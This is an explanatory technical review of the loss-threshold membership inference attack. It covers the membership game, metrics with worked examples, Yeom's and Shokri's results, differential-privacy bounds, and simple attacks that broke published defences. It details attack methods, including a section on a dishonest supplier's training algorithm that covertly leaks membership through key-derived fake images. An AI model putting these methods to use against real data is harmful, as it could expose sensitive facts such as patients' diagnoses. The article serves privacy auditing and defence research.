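# The loss-threshold membership inference attack: from image classifiers to language models

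## What is membership inference, and how is success measured?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular example was in a machine learning model's training data. The attacker has the example, perhaps a patient's record or a page of a novel, and some access to the trained model, but no list of the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) analysed the simplest attack of this kind, which uses only the model's loss on the example, a measure of how badly the model predicts it. If the loss is below a fixed cut-off, the attacker guesses that the example was in the training data.

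The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces membership inference to work by Homer and colleagues on genomic data, where the task was to tell from statistics about a pool of people whether one person's data was in the pool. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) then applied the same question to trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

### Loss, and why training lowers it

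A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. For one photograph, it might return 90% for "dog", 7% for "cat" and 3% for all other classes combined. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are often millions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights using a training set, a collection of examples with their correct labels.

The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define as

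loss = −log(p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label and the logarithm is the natural one. A model that gives the correct label 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that example. At 50% the loss is 0.69, at 10% it is 2.30, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. (Language models have a loss of the same form for each word or word piece they predict, and perplexity is the exponential of its average.)

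Training runs in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of training examples, works out how the batch's loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the batch's loss),

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The step acts directly on the examples in the batch. An example outside the training set gains only so far as the weights have picked up something that holds for it too. Sometimes they have picked up nothing of the sort: Carlini and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zhang and colleagues that standard networks can memorise a dataset whose labels are entirely random, where there is no pattern to carry over to anything else.

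Real training sets do contain patterns, so training also lowers the loss on unseen examples, but usually by less. The generalization gap is the difference between a model's average loss (or error) on unseen data and on its training data. A model with a large gap overfits. Even careful training can leave a gap. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using several techniques to reduce overfitting. The classifier reached 92% accuracy on unseen pictures, but its accuracy on the training pictures was still 8 percentage points higher.

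A member is an example that was in the training data, and a non-member is one that was not. Members have lower loss than non-members on average, but a strange picture can have a high loss even if it is a member, and an easy picture can have a very low loss even if it is not.

### Why membership can matter

Membership in a training set can itself be sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV or cancer, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set learns the diagnosis (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026, *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*). Shokri and colleagues' attack reached over 70% accuracy on a model of hospital discharges in Texas. More recently, Moritz Knolle of the Technical University of Munich and colleagues audited medical models on seven large clinical datasets. According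 to 赵 (2026), in *医疗AI模型存在隐私风险*, they could identify some individual patients as members almost without error, and patients with rare diseases or from ethnic minorities were at higher risk.

Jebreel and colleagues nonetheless think the danger is overstated, at least for classifiers. If the training set covers only part of a population, several people may fit what the attacker knows, and any one of them can plausibly deny being the person in the data. If it covers the whole population, everyone is a member and the attack reveals nothing. This argument is strongest against an attacker who has only a partial description of someone and weaker against one who has the exact record, though Jebreel and colleagues consider that much knowledge unrealistic.

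In copyright disputes, the data's owner wants to know whether a model was trained on it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, and developers seldom publish what they trained on. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O’Reilly and Strauss (2025) used a membership inference attack to test whether OpenAI had trained its models on 34 copyrighted O'Reilly books. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a court should accept such a result when the accused developer may have disguised the training text while keeping its meaning.

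Developers also need to know about membership for their own tests, since a benchmark is a poor measure of a model that was trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the company's decision to drop a popular set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI had used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Such recitation is good evidence of membership, but a membership inference attack is meant to work even on examples that the model cannot recite.

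Regulators are interested in membership inference because the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not apply to a truly anonymous model, so somebody has to check whether a given model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2024), named membership inference among the attacks that a developer might test against, and warned that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only. CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives similar advice in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). In its example, a network learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use, and one appliance is rare. The network may be much more confident about that appliance in the homes it trained on, and an attacker could use this difference to infer which homes supplied the data. Through the *PANAME* project, CNIL and three partners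 set out to build a shared software library for privacy tests of AI models.

### The membership game

To compare attacks, researchers need a setting in which someone knows the right answer. They use a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues give, it goes like this:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a larger population of examples and trains a model on it. This is the target model, the one whose training data the attack asks about.
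2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. If the coin shows heads, the challenger picks a random example from the training set. If it shows tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same population, making sure that it is not in the training set.
4. The challenger hands over the example with its correct label and lets the attacker query the target model.
5. The attacker answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

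*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still presents the game in the same form. In experiments, researchers often set up the game by splitting one dataset at random. For example, Carlini and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-10 and kept the other 25,000 images as non-members.

Members and fresh examples must come from the same population. Otherwise, an attacker could win by telling the two sources apart, without using the model. Yeom and colleagues applied this requirement more strictly by drawing the fresh example from the whole population, without checking that it lies outside the training set, so it may happen to be a member. They allowed this because removing members from the fresh draws would make some examples more likely than others to be non-members, and an attacker who knew the population could exploit that without learning anything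 from the model. Under their rule, the example alone carries no information about the coin. However, the best possible score falls short of perfect by the probability of drawing a training example twice, which is tiny in practice.

The attacker has black-box access to the model, as a customer of an online service might. They can submit an input and see the class probabilities, but they can't see the model's weights. Because the attacker also knows the correct label, they can compute the loss from a single query. If the service returns only the predicted class, the attacker can't compute the loss and needs a different method.

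Carlini and colleagues' game also lets the attacker draw more examples from the population, and many attacks use them to build reference models. A reference model is one the attacker trains or borrows to learn how hard an example is for a model like the target. Researchers also call it a shadow model, a term Shokri and colleagues used for models they trained themselves so they would know exactly which examples were members.

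### Measures of success

An attack usually gives each example a score, and a cut-off determines which examples it labels as members. At a given cut-off, the true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Neither rate means much alone, because an attack that labels every example as a member gets 100% on both.

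Two common summaries combine them. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally common, as the coin makes them:

balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Guessing gives 50%. Membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, puts the same information on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1:

membership advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

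Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has the target model's loss on five members and five non-members. The table lists these ten examples from lowest to highest loss. Each row gives the results for a cut-off just above that row's loss, so the attack classifies that example and every example listed above it as members.

| Loss | Probability of correct label | Truth | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Membership advantage | Balanced accuracy |
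|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | non-member | 0% | 20% | −0.2 | 40% |
| 0.04 | 96% | member | 20% | 20% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 91% | member | 40% | 20% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 86% | member | 60% | 20% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.30 | 74% | non-member | 60% | 40% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 67% | member | 80% | 40% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 50% | non-member | 80% | 60% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.90 | 41% | member | 100% | 60% | 0.4 | 70% |
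| 1.50 | 22% | non-member | 100% | 80% | 0.2 | 60% |
| 2.60 | 7% | non-member | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

The members' average loss is 0.32 and the non-members' is 1.02, so the generalization gap in this small sample is about 0.7. Three cut-offs reach the best balanced accuracy of 70%, but the lowest wrongly labels one in five non-members as members, while the highest wrongly labels three in five.

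The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the results for all cut-offs at once. It plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. With a cut-off of zero, the attack calls nothing a member, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the cut-off rises, each member it passes moves the curve up by a fifth, and each non-member moves it right by a fifth. Here the curve first moves right, because the lowest loss belongs to a non-member. It then moves up three times, right once, up once, right once, up once, and right twice to finish in the top right corner. Random guessing would produce a curve close to the diagonal between these two corners.

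The area under this curve, the AUC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the chance that a random member looks more member-like than a random non-member, so we can compute it by counting the member/non-member pairs in which the member has the lower loss. A tie would count as half a pair. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. The members with losses of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15 each have a lower loss than four of the non-members, the member at 0.40 has a lower loss than three, and the member at 0.90 has a lower loss than two. The total is 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 17 pairs out of 25, which gives an AUC of 0.68. Guessing would give 0.5. Rosenblat and colleagues, using a different attack, reported an AUC of 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on the paywalled parts of the O'Reilly books.

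An AUC gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including the parts where the attack wrongly labels most non-members as members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. In the invented example, an attacker who must avoid all false positives has to set the cut-off below 0.02, which also misses every member. The true-positive rate is then 0%, even though the attack's AUC is 0.68. Ten examples are far too few for a finer measurement, because with fewer than 1,000 non-members a single false positive exceeds a rate of 0.1%.

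Precision, the share of accusations that are correct, depends also on how common members are. At a cut-off of 0.20 the attack accuses three members and one non-member, a precision of 75%. Outside the game members may be much rarer than one in two. Jebreel and colleagues use the formula

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where p is now the share of members among the examples the attacker might test, and TPR and FPR are the two rates. They set p at 10% and require a precision of at least 95%. With p at 10%, the same cut-off has a precision of 25%. To reach 95% while still finding 60% of the members, the attack would have to bring its false-positive rate down from 20% to about 0.35%.

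## How does the original attack work, and what does it show about overfitting?

A year before the loss-threshold attack appeared, Shokri and colleagues published a far more expensive one. They treated membership inference as a classification problem of its own, and trained a second model to look at the target model's output and answer "member" or "non-member". The training examples for that second model came from shadow models:

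1. The attacker collects data that resembles the target's training data and draws from it many pairs of equal-sized sets, one for training and one to hold back.
2. On each training set the attacker trains a shadow model, using the same kind of model as the target or the same commercial service.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model on its own training set and on the held-back set, and records the class probabilities with the label "in" or "out".
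4. From these records the attacker trains the attack classifier. There is a separate one for each class, because a model's probabilities look different for, say, cats and trucks.
5. The attacker queries the target model on the example in question and passes its probabilities to the attack classifier for that class.

Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models each for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 50 for the MNIST handwritten digits and 20 for a set of shopping records. The attack could work without real data for the shadow models. Against a shopping model trained on Google's service, its precision was 0.935 when the shadow models were trained on real records and 0.795 when they were trained on synthetic records generated only from how often each product was bought.

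The attack's success varied widely between target models and tended to be greater for those that overfit more. Shokri and colleagues used Google's service to train five models on the shopping records, which they had sorted into between two and 100 types of customer. Half of the examples in each test were members, so random guessing would have a precision of 0.5.

| Number of classes | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unseen data | Gap | Precision of the attack |
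|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 |

The number of classes also changes down the table, along with the gap. A model with more classes returns more numbers for the attack classifier to work with, and Shokri and colleagues thought this mattered too. Their attack couldn't settle whether it did, because a trained classifier learns whatever pattern separates its "in" records from its "out" records but doesn't show what that pattern is. Yeom and colleagues therefore analysed attacks simple enough to prove results about.

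### Member if classified correctly

The first of their two attacks works only if the loss can't exceed some maximum, B. The attacker computes the target model's loss on the example, then answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise, rather than applying a cut-off. If B is 1 and the loss is 0.3, the attacker answers "non-member" 30% of the time.

The advantage of this attack takes three lines to work out. Averaged over members, the probability of answering "non-member" is their average loss divided by B, and the same goes for fresh examples. So

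true-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on members)/B,

false-positive rate = 1 − (average loss on fresh examples)/B,

membership advantage = (average loss on fresh examples − average loss on members)/B = generalization gap/B.

Overfitting is sufficient for leakage in the sense that an attacker can turn any generalization gap in a bounded loss into an advantage. This holds regardless of the kind of model, the kind of data or how the losses spread around their average.

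Cross-entropy loss has no maximum, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. It does apply to a cruder loss, the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the model picks the right class and 1 otherwise. Here B = 1 and the coin is no longer random, so the attacker calls every correctly classified example a member and every misclassified one a non-member. The advantage is the model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on unseen data. This attack needs only the predicted class from the model, so it works even on a service that hides its probabilities.

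*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) names this rule the gap attack and gives its balanced accuracy as

1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained, which has a gap of 8 percentage points, the formula gives a balanced accuracy of 54%. The rule is crude because it labels every non-member that the model classifies correctly as a member, so for a classifier with 92% accuracy on unseen images, its false-positive rate is 92%. It is mainly useful as a baseline, since an attack that uses the model's probabilities should do better than one that ignores them. Thresholding the cross-entropy loss beats this baseline on the same classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 60%.

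An earlier experiment by Shokri and colleagues fits the formula well. To test a possible defence, they made two target models return only the predicted class. Their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66% on shopping records and from 83% to 73% on Texas hospital records. The models' accuracy on unseen data was 66% and 55%, respectively. If both models classified their training data almost perfectly, the gap attack would have scored about 67% and 72.5%, so the shadow models apparently added almost nothing without the probabilities.

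### A threshold on the error

Later papers call the second attack the Yeom attack. Yeom and colleagues worked it out for regression, where a model predicts a number, such as the weekly dose of a drug, and the error is the true value minus the prediction. They assumed that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviation σ_S on the training data and a larger one, σ_D, on the population. The attacker sees one error and determines which of the two curves makes it more likely.

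Small errors are more likely under the narrow curve and large errors under the wide one. The two curves cross at the same distance on either side of zero, and that distance is the cut-off:

cut-off = σ_D × √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)), where r = σ_D/σ_S.

The attacker answers "member" if the error, ignoring its sign, is below the cut-off. Regression models usually train on the squared error, so this is the same as a cut-off on the loss. The membership advantage is then

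erf(r × √(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1))),

where erf is the error function: erf(x/√2) is the probability that a value from a bell curve lies within x standard deviations of its mean.

If errors are typically twice as large on unseen data as on training data, then r = 2. The square root is √(0.693/3) = 0.481, and the advantage is erf(0.961) − erf(0.481) = 0.826 − 0.503, or about 0.32. The cut-off is 1.36 times σ_S, and 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors below it. A ratio of 1.5 gives an advantage of about 0.19, and a ratio of 5 gives about 0.65. With a ratio of 1, the curves coincide and the attacker can only guess.

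An attacker may not know both standard deviations, since developers often publish just one. Yeom and colleagues suggested assuming that the model doesn't overfit badly, in which case the best cut-off is close to σ_S. This cut-off correctly flags 68% of members, whatever the ratio between the standard deviations. At a ratio of 2 it also wrongly flags 38% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.30, which is only slightly less than an attacker who knew both values could achieve. The gap is larger when a model overfits heavily, because the advantage with this cut-off can never exceed 0.68.

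The experiments tested both versions of the attack on linear models and decision trees, using data on gene expression in rat eyes, drug doses for 4,819 patients taking warfarin, and the film ratings of 2,416 Netflix users. When the attacker knew both values, the measured advantage agreed with the formula. When the attacker knew only σ_S, the attack did much better than predicted, and sometimes better than with both values. This happened because errors on training data cluster much more tightly around zero than they would under a bell curve, so a cut-off closer to zero than the "optimal" one often works better.

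### Setting the threshold for image classifiers

Cross-entropy loss on an image classifier fits these assumptions even less well, because it is never negative and its distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. Yeom and colleagues used a threshold anyway and set it at the average training loss, which developers often report. The attacker queries the model once and answers "member" if the example's loss is below that average.

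The members' average loss is a convenient threshold but not necessarily a good one. In the previous section's invented example of ten losses, that average is 0.32. Using it as the threshold labels three of the five members and two of the five non-members as members, an advantage of 0.2, while other thresholds reach 0.4. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, noted that using the best threshold would strengthen the attack, though it gives the attacker information that a real one might not have. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* offers a procedure for choosing a threshold to suit a particular attacker's goal, and applies it to Yeom's attack.

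Carlini and colleagues use the negative loss as the attack's score and vary the threshold across its full range, which produces the whole ROC curve. So a later paper's result for "the LOSS attack" may cover every possible threshold, whereas Yeom and colleagues tested one.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) made a theoretical case for the method in *White-box vs Black-box*. They modelled training as a random process that is more likely to produce weights with a low total loss on the training set. Under that assumption, the best possible attack needs only the target model's loss on the example from that model, so access to the weights gives an attacker no advantage. The best attack compares this loss with a threshold specific to each example. Using one threshold for all examples is an approximation, which they found to be roughly equivalent to Yeom's attack.

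### One query against a hundred models

To compare their attack with the shadow-model attack, Yeom and colleagues trained small image classifiers based on the VGG design. Each had two pairs of convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns, and a step after each pair that shrank the result. Two final layers turned the patterns into class probabilities. They tried eight layer widths, but for this comparison they matched the size Shokri and colleagues had used. They took 17,500 images from MNIST and 15,000 from each CIFAR dataset, trained on a random half and kept the other half as non-members.

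The loss-threshold attack found over 99% of the members on all three datasets, as the shadow-model attack had. So more than 99% of training images had a below-average loss, which is possible only if a few images with very high losses pull the average up. Since almost every member passes the test, the attack's success depends on how many non-members also pass.

With equal numbers of members and non-members, precision and the true-positive rate together determine the false-positive rate:

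false-positive rate = true-positive rate × (1 − precision)/precision.

The table uses an assumed true-positive rate of 0.99 throughout. Its last column gives the largest difference between training and test accuracy that Yeom and colleagues measured for this network design, across all the sizes they tested.

| Dataset | Precision, loss threshold | False-positive rate | Advantage | Precision, shadow models | Advantage | Largest accuracy gap |
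|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.517 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 44% | 0.55 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 14% | 0.85 | above 0.99 | about 0.98 | 0.82 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the loss-threshold attack used one query and one published number to achieve most of the success of an attack that used a hundred shadow models. On MNIST, both attacks were close to guessing. The comparison is rough because the two teams attacked different models. For CIFAR-10, the figures of 0.72 and 0.74 are the medians across classes that Shokri and colleagues reported for training sets of 10,000 and 5,000 images, the sizes on either side of Yeom's 7,500. For MNIST, Shokri and colleagues attacked a model from Google's service, whose design they didn't know.

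The accuracy gaps also come from a separate set of networks, which Yeom and colleagues trained with an altered algorithm (described below), but they are very close to the loss threshold's advantages. An attacker who ignored the probabilities and called every correctly classified image a member would have had an advantage equal to the accuracy gap. On networks like these, knowing the exact loss may therefore have helped little beyond knowing whether the model classified the image correctly.

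The two rules give different results on a better-trained network. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Carlini and colleagues has a gap of only 0.08, and the loss threshold, at the best cut-off, has an advantage of about 0.2. That is much less than 0.55 but two and a half times the gap. The high precision in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much a carefully trained classifier leaks. Shokri's largest CIFAR-10 model classified only 60% of unseen pictures correctly and his CIFAR-100 model only 20%, and few developers would release a classifier that inaccurate.

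*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) surveyed attacks on many models and found that the best attack's advantage was always between half the accuracy gap and the whole gap. On Yeom's scale, the gap attack alone would reach that upper limit, and no attack could exceed it. The finding makes more sense if advantage here means the attack's accuracy above 50%, which is half of Yeom's measure. Even then, the attack on Carlini's classifier exceeds the limit, with accuracy 10 points above guessing and a gap of 8 points. The limit therefore seems to be a pattern in the models tested rather than a general rule.

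### How much of the leakage does overfitting explain?

By Yeom's result for bounded losses, a gap guarantees some leakage. The gap need not measure all of it, though, and the best early evidence for this is in Shokri's results. On the shopping records with 100 classes, Shokri and colleagues compared three models from commercial services:

| Service | Accuracy gap | Median precision of the attack |
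|---|---|---|
| Amazon, default settings | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, longer training | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Google | 0.34 | 0.94 |

Of the two Amazon models, the one that overfits more also leaks more about which records it was trained on. Google's model leaks the most of the three, even though it overfits the least. Shokri and colleagues concluded that leakage depends on a model's structure and type as well as on how much it overfits.

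They also changed the amount of overfitting directly, which is stronger evidence than comparing different services. Adding a penalty on large weights when training their own shopping model improved both generalization and privacy. The model's accuracy on unseen data rose from 66% to 72%, and the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. A penalty ten times stronger reduced the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%.

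*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that most attacks become more accurate as the gap between training and test accuracy grows, across different datasets, models and training algorithms. However, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes in its review of earlier literature that attacks can succeed at different rates on two models with similar overfitting, and that some studies found more accurate models to be more vulnerable.

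The accuracy gap is a useful warning, but another statistic better predicts how much a particular model leaks. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) tested how well various easily computed statistics predict a model's vulnerability to a much stronger attack. The accuracy gap was an imperfect predictor, and the gap in average loss was worse. The share of non-members that the loss-threshold attack correctly rejects was reliable for models with accuracy gaps from nearly zero to over 50 percentage points.

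The generalization gap is a difference between two average losses, so it can be zero even when the losses of members and non-members are distributed differently. In an extreme invented case, every member has a loss of exactly 0.5, while half of the non-members have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero. Yet an attacker who knows the pattern can identify every member without a mistake, and even a single cut-off just above 0.5 has an advantage of 0.5. More realistically, a model may generalize well on ordinary examples and still memorise a few odd ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) studies training examples of this kind, which stay vulnerable in models that do not overfit, and cites earlier work suggesting that a model may have to memorise some rare examples to generalize as well as possible.

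### A model that leaks without overfitting

Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is not necessary for leakage by building a training algorithm that leaks on purpose. They imagined a dishonest supplier, perhaps of a software library or a cloud service, who trains models on customers' private data and shares some secret keys with an attacker. The scheme works like this:

1. For each training image, the algorithm uses a secret key to compute a second, random-looking image and a random label to go with it. The same image and key always give the same result.
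2. The algorithm repeats this with every key. It adds all the fake images and labels to the training set and trains the model as usual.
3. To test a real image, the attacker uses the same keys to compute its fake images and labels, and queries the model on the fake images.
4. If the model returns the expected label every time, the attacker answers "member".

If the image was in the training set, the model has memorised the random labels. Otherwise, the model wasn't trained on those fake images and can match their labels only by luck, which should happen about once in a thousand tries with ten classes and three keys, and about once in a million with 100 classes. Nobody who sends the model ordinary photographs will ever send one of the fake images by chance, so the model's accuracy on real data and its generalization gap stay nearly the same.

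The proof uses an idealised model that looks up the fake images in a table. Yeom and colleagues tested whether a real network has the capacity to memorise these images and still do its job, using three keys on the same image datasets. Accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. In all but the smallest networks, the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 0.98 on CIFAR-100.

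On MNIST, the larger networks had an accuracy gap below 0.02, and thresholding the loss of a normally trained network gave an advantage of 0.02. With the altered algorithm, the gap stayed tiny but the advantage rose above 0.9. Across the three datasets, there was no visible relation between how much a network overfitted and how much it leaked to the attacker who held the keys.

This proves that such a leak is possible, but it doesn't describe ordinary training. It does mean that matching training and test losses are not enough to certify a model as private. A loss-threshold attack on the real images would also miss the leak, because the signal is in the model's answers to inputs that only the attacker knows how to construct.

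An honest developer can also add to leakage by accident. Pixel changes that a person wouldn't notice can easily make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and robust training counters this by teaching the model to keep its prediction when the image changes slightly. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, suspected that such a model's predictions would be more stable around its training images than around others. They measured how much they had to alter each image before the prediction changed, and used one shadow model to learn which distances indicated membership. On a set of 1,560 photographs of 12 people's faces, this attack had an accuracy of up to 90%, well above what the ordinary accuracy gap gave. However, the attack needs more than black-box access, and the leakage still comes from a kind of overfitting, because the robustness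 carries over poorly from training images to new ones.

### A limit on every attack

If a small gap does not guarantee privacy, a guarantee has to come from the training algorithm. The standard guarantee is differential privacy. A training algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example with another never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than e^ε. With ε = 0 the model would ignore its training data, and larger values allow each example more influence. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far one example can move the weights at each step and then adding random noise.

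The definition puts a ceiling on membership advantage. Take any attack and any example, and compare a model trained with the example to one trained with another in its place. The probability that the attacker answers "member" can differ between the two by a factor of at most e^ε. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate,

and subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides gives

membership advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) × false-positive rate ≤ e^ε − 1.

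This is the first theorem in the paper by Yeom and colleagues. It covers every attack in the game, including those not yet invented, and would rule out the scheme with the secret keys. But it is rather loose: according to the 2020 version of the paper, the limit excludes nothing unless ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69), because above that value the limit exceeds 1.

Later proofs tightened the limit, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) recounts. Erlingsson and colleagues rearranged the same inequality to show that the false-positive rate is at least e^−ε times the true-positive rate, which gives a limit of 1 − e^−ε. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) combines the condition on "member" answers with the matching one on "non-member" answers to get a limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

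| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^−ε | (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | no limit | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Erlingsson and colleagues also apply their limit in reverse, using an attack's result to audit a privacy claim. If an attack achieves an advantage of γ, the training algorithm can't have been private with any ε below −ln(1 − γ). An advantage of 0.85, like the one on CIFAR-100, would rule out every ε below about 1.9.

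They tried this on simple models of the shopping records, using Yeom's attack with the false-positive rate fixed at 5%. A model with enough noise to guarantee ε = 1 kept only 14% of the accuracy of ordinary training. A model with far less noise kept 92%, but the best available proof guaranteed only ε = 100, which permits almost any leakage. The attack showed only that ε was at least 0.05, so the true value could lie anywhere in between. Erlingsson and colleagues thought both bounds were loose, because the proofs allow for the worst possible case and the attack is so simple.

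## Why are newer attacks compared with it?

The loss-threshold attack is a useful baseline because it is simple, though that simplicity also makes it a loose audit. It takes little computation, so researchers can run it beside a new attack to see how much the new one adds. Newer membership inference attacks may need hundreds of shadow models, many queries about a single example, or the target model's weights. If such an attack does no better than the loss threshold on the same model, its extra computation or assumptions aren't justified.

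The loss-threshold attack needs one query, no training and no extra data, and it reduces the model's answer to one number. Yeom and colleagues proved that a gap between training and test loss always yields an advantage if the loss is bounded, so anyone who knows a classifier's accuracy gap can tell how well a very simple attack will do without running it. The attack also involves no randomness. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite a comparison in which six newer attacks flagged quite different examples as members from one run to the next. Of the examples flagged in either of two runs, fewer than 40% were flagged in both, and only the loss-based attack stayed consistent.

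The loss also seems to be the right number to use. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, compared the loss, the model's highest class probability, and the entropy of its output (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes) on CIFAR images. The loss gave the highest AUC.

### Two defences that looked stronger than they were

The best argument for keeping a simple baseline comes from tests of defences. In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2021) re-examined two defences whose designers had tested them with neural networks trained to recognise members. Adversarial regularization, by Nasr and colleagues, trains the target model against such a network, so that the model learns both to predict well and to evade its detection. MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds noise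 to the probabilities it returns. The noise pushes an attack network's output to 0.5, equivalent to a random guess, without changing the predicted class. Both teams reported attack accuracies close to 50%.

Song and Mittal attacked the same kinds of models with thresholds on four simple metrics:

- Correctness: the attacker answers "member" if the model picks the right class. This is the gap attack from the previous section.
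- Confidence: the attacker answers "member" if the probability of the correct label is high enough. Since the loss is −log(p), a cut-off on p is also a cut-off on the loss, so with one cut-off for all classes this is the plain loss-threshold attack. Song and Mittal refined it by learning a separate cut-off for each class from a shadow model.
- Entropy: the attacker answers "member" if the model is sure of its answer. This ignores the correct label, so a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer.
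- Modified entropy: Song and Mittal's own refinement, which brings the label back in. With p for the probability of the correct label and q for that of each wrong one, it is −(1 − p) log(p) − Σ q log(1 − q). A certain right answer scores 0 and a certain wrong one scores infinity.

The table gives attack accuracy on defended models. Purchase100 and Texas100 are the shopping and hospital records described earlier, each divided into 100 classes. Location30 contains check-ins from the Foursquare app.

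| Defence | Data | Reported by the designers | Song and Mittal's best attack | Correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularization | Purchase100 | 51.6% | 59.5% | 58.1% |
| Adversarial regularization | Texas100 | 51.0% | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| MemGuard | Location30 | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| MemGuard | Texas100 | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

Most of the damage to MemGuard comes from the gap attack, the crudest one. MemGuard doesn't change the predicted class, so it can't affect this attack. The Texas100 model correctly classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of unseen ones. The formula for the gap attack gives an accuracy of 74.1% from those two figures, which was enough to show, without running an attack, that 50.3% was too low.

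Against adversarial regularization, using the probabilities does improve on using correctness alone. On Texas100, the plain loss threshold reached 55.5%, barely more than correctness, but separate thresholds for each class raised this to 58.6%. Setting these thresholds requires a shadow model and data to train it on.

Song and Mittal attribute the neural networks' failure to find this to poorly chosen settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, which a threshold doesn't have. In MemGuard's case, four of the six attacks its designers tried also didn't account for the defence. Song and Mittal recommend running simple attacks alongside neural ones, because the simple ones aren't always more accurate. On the Location30 model without any defence, the neural attack reached 81.1% and the best threshold 78.1%.

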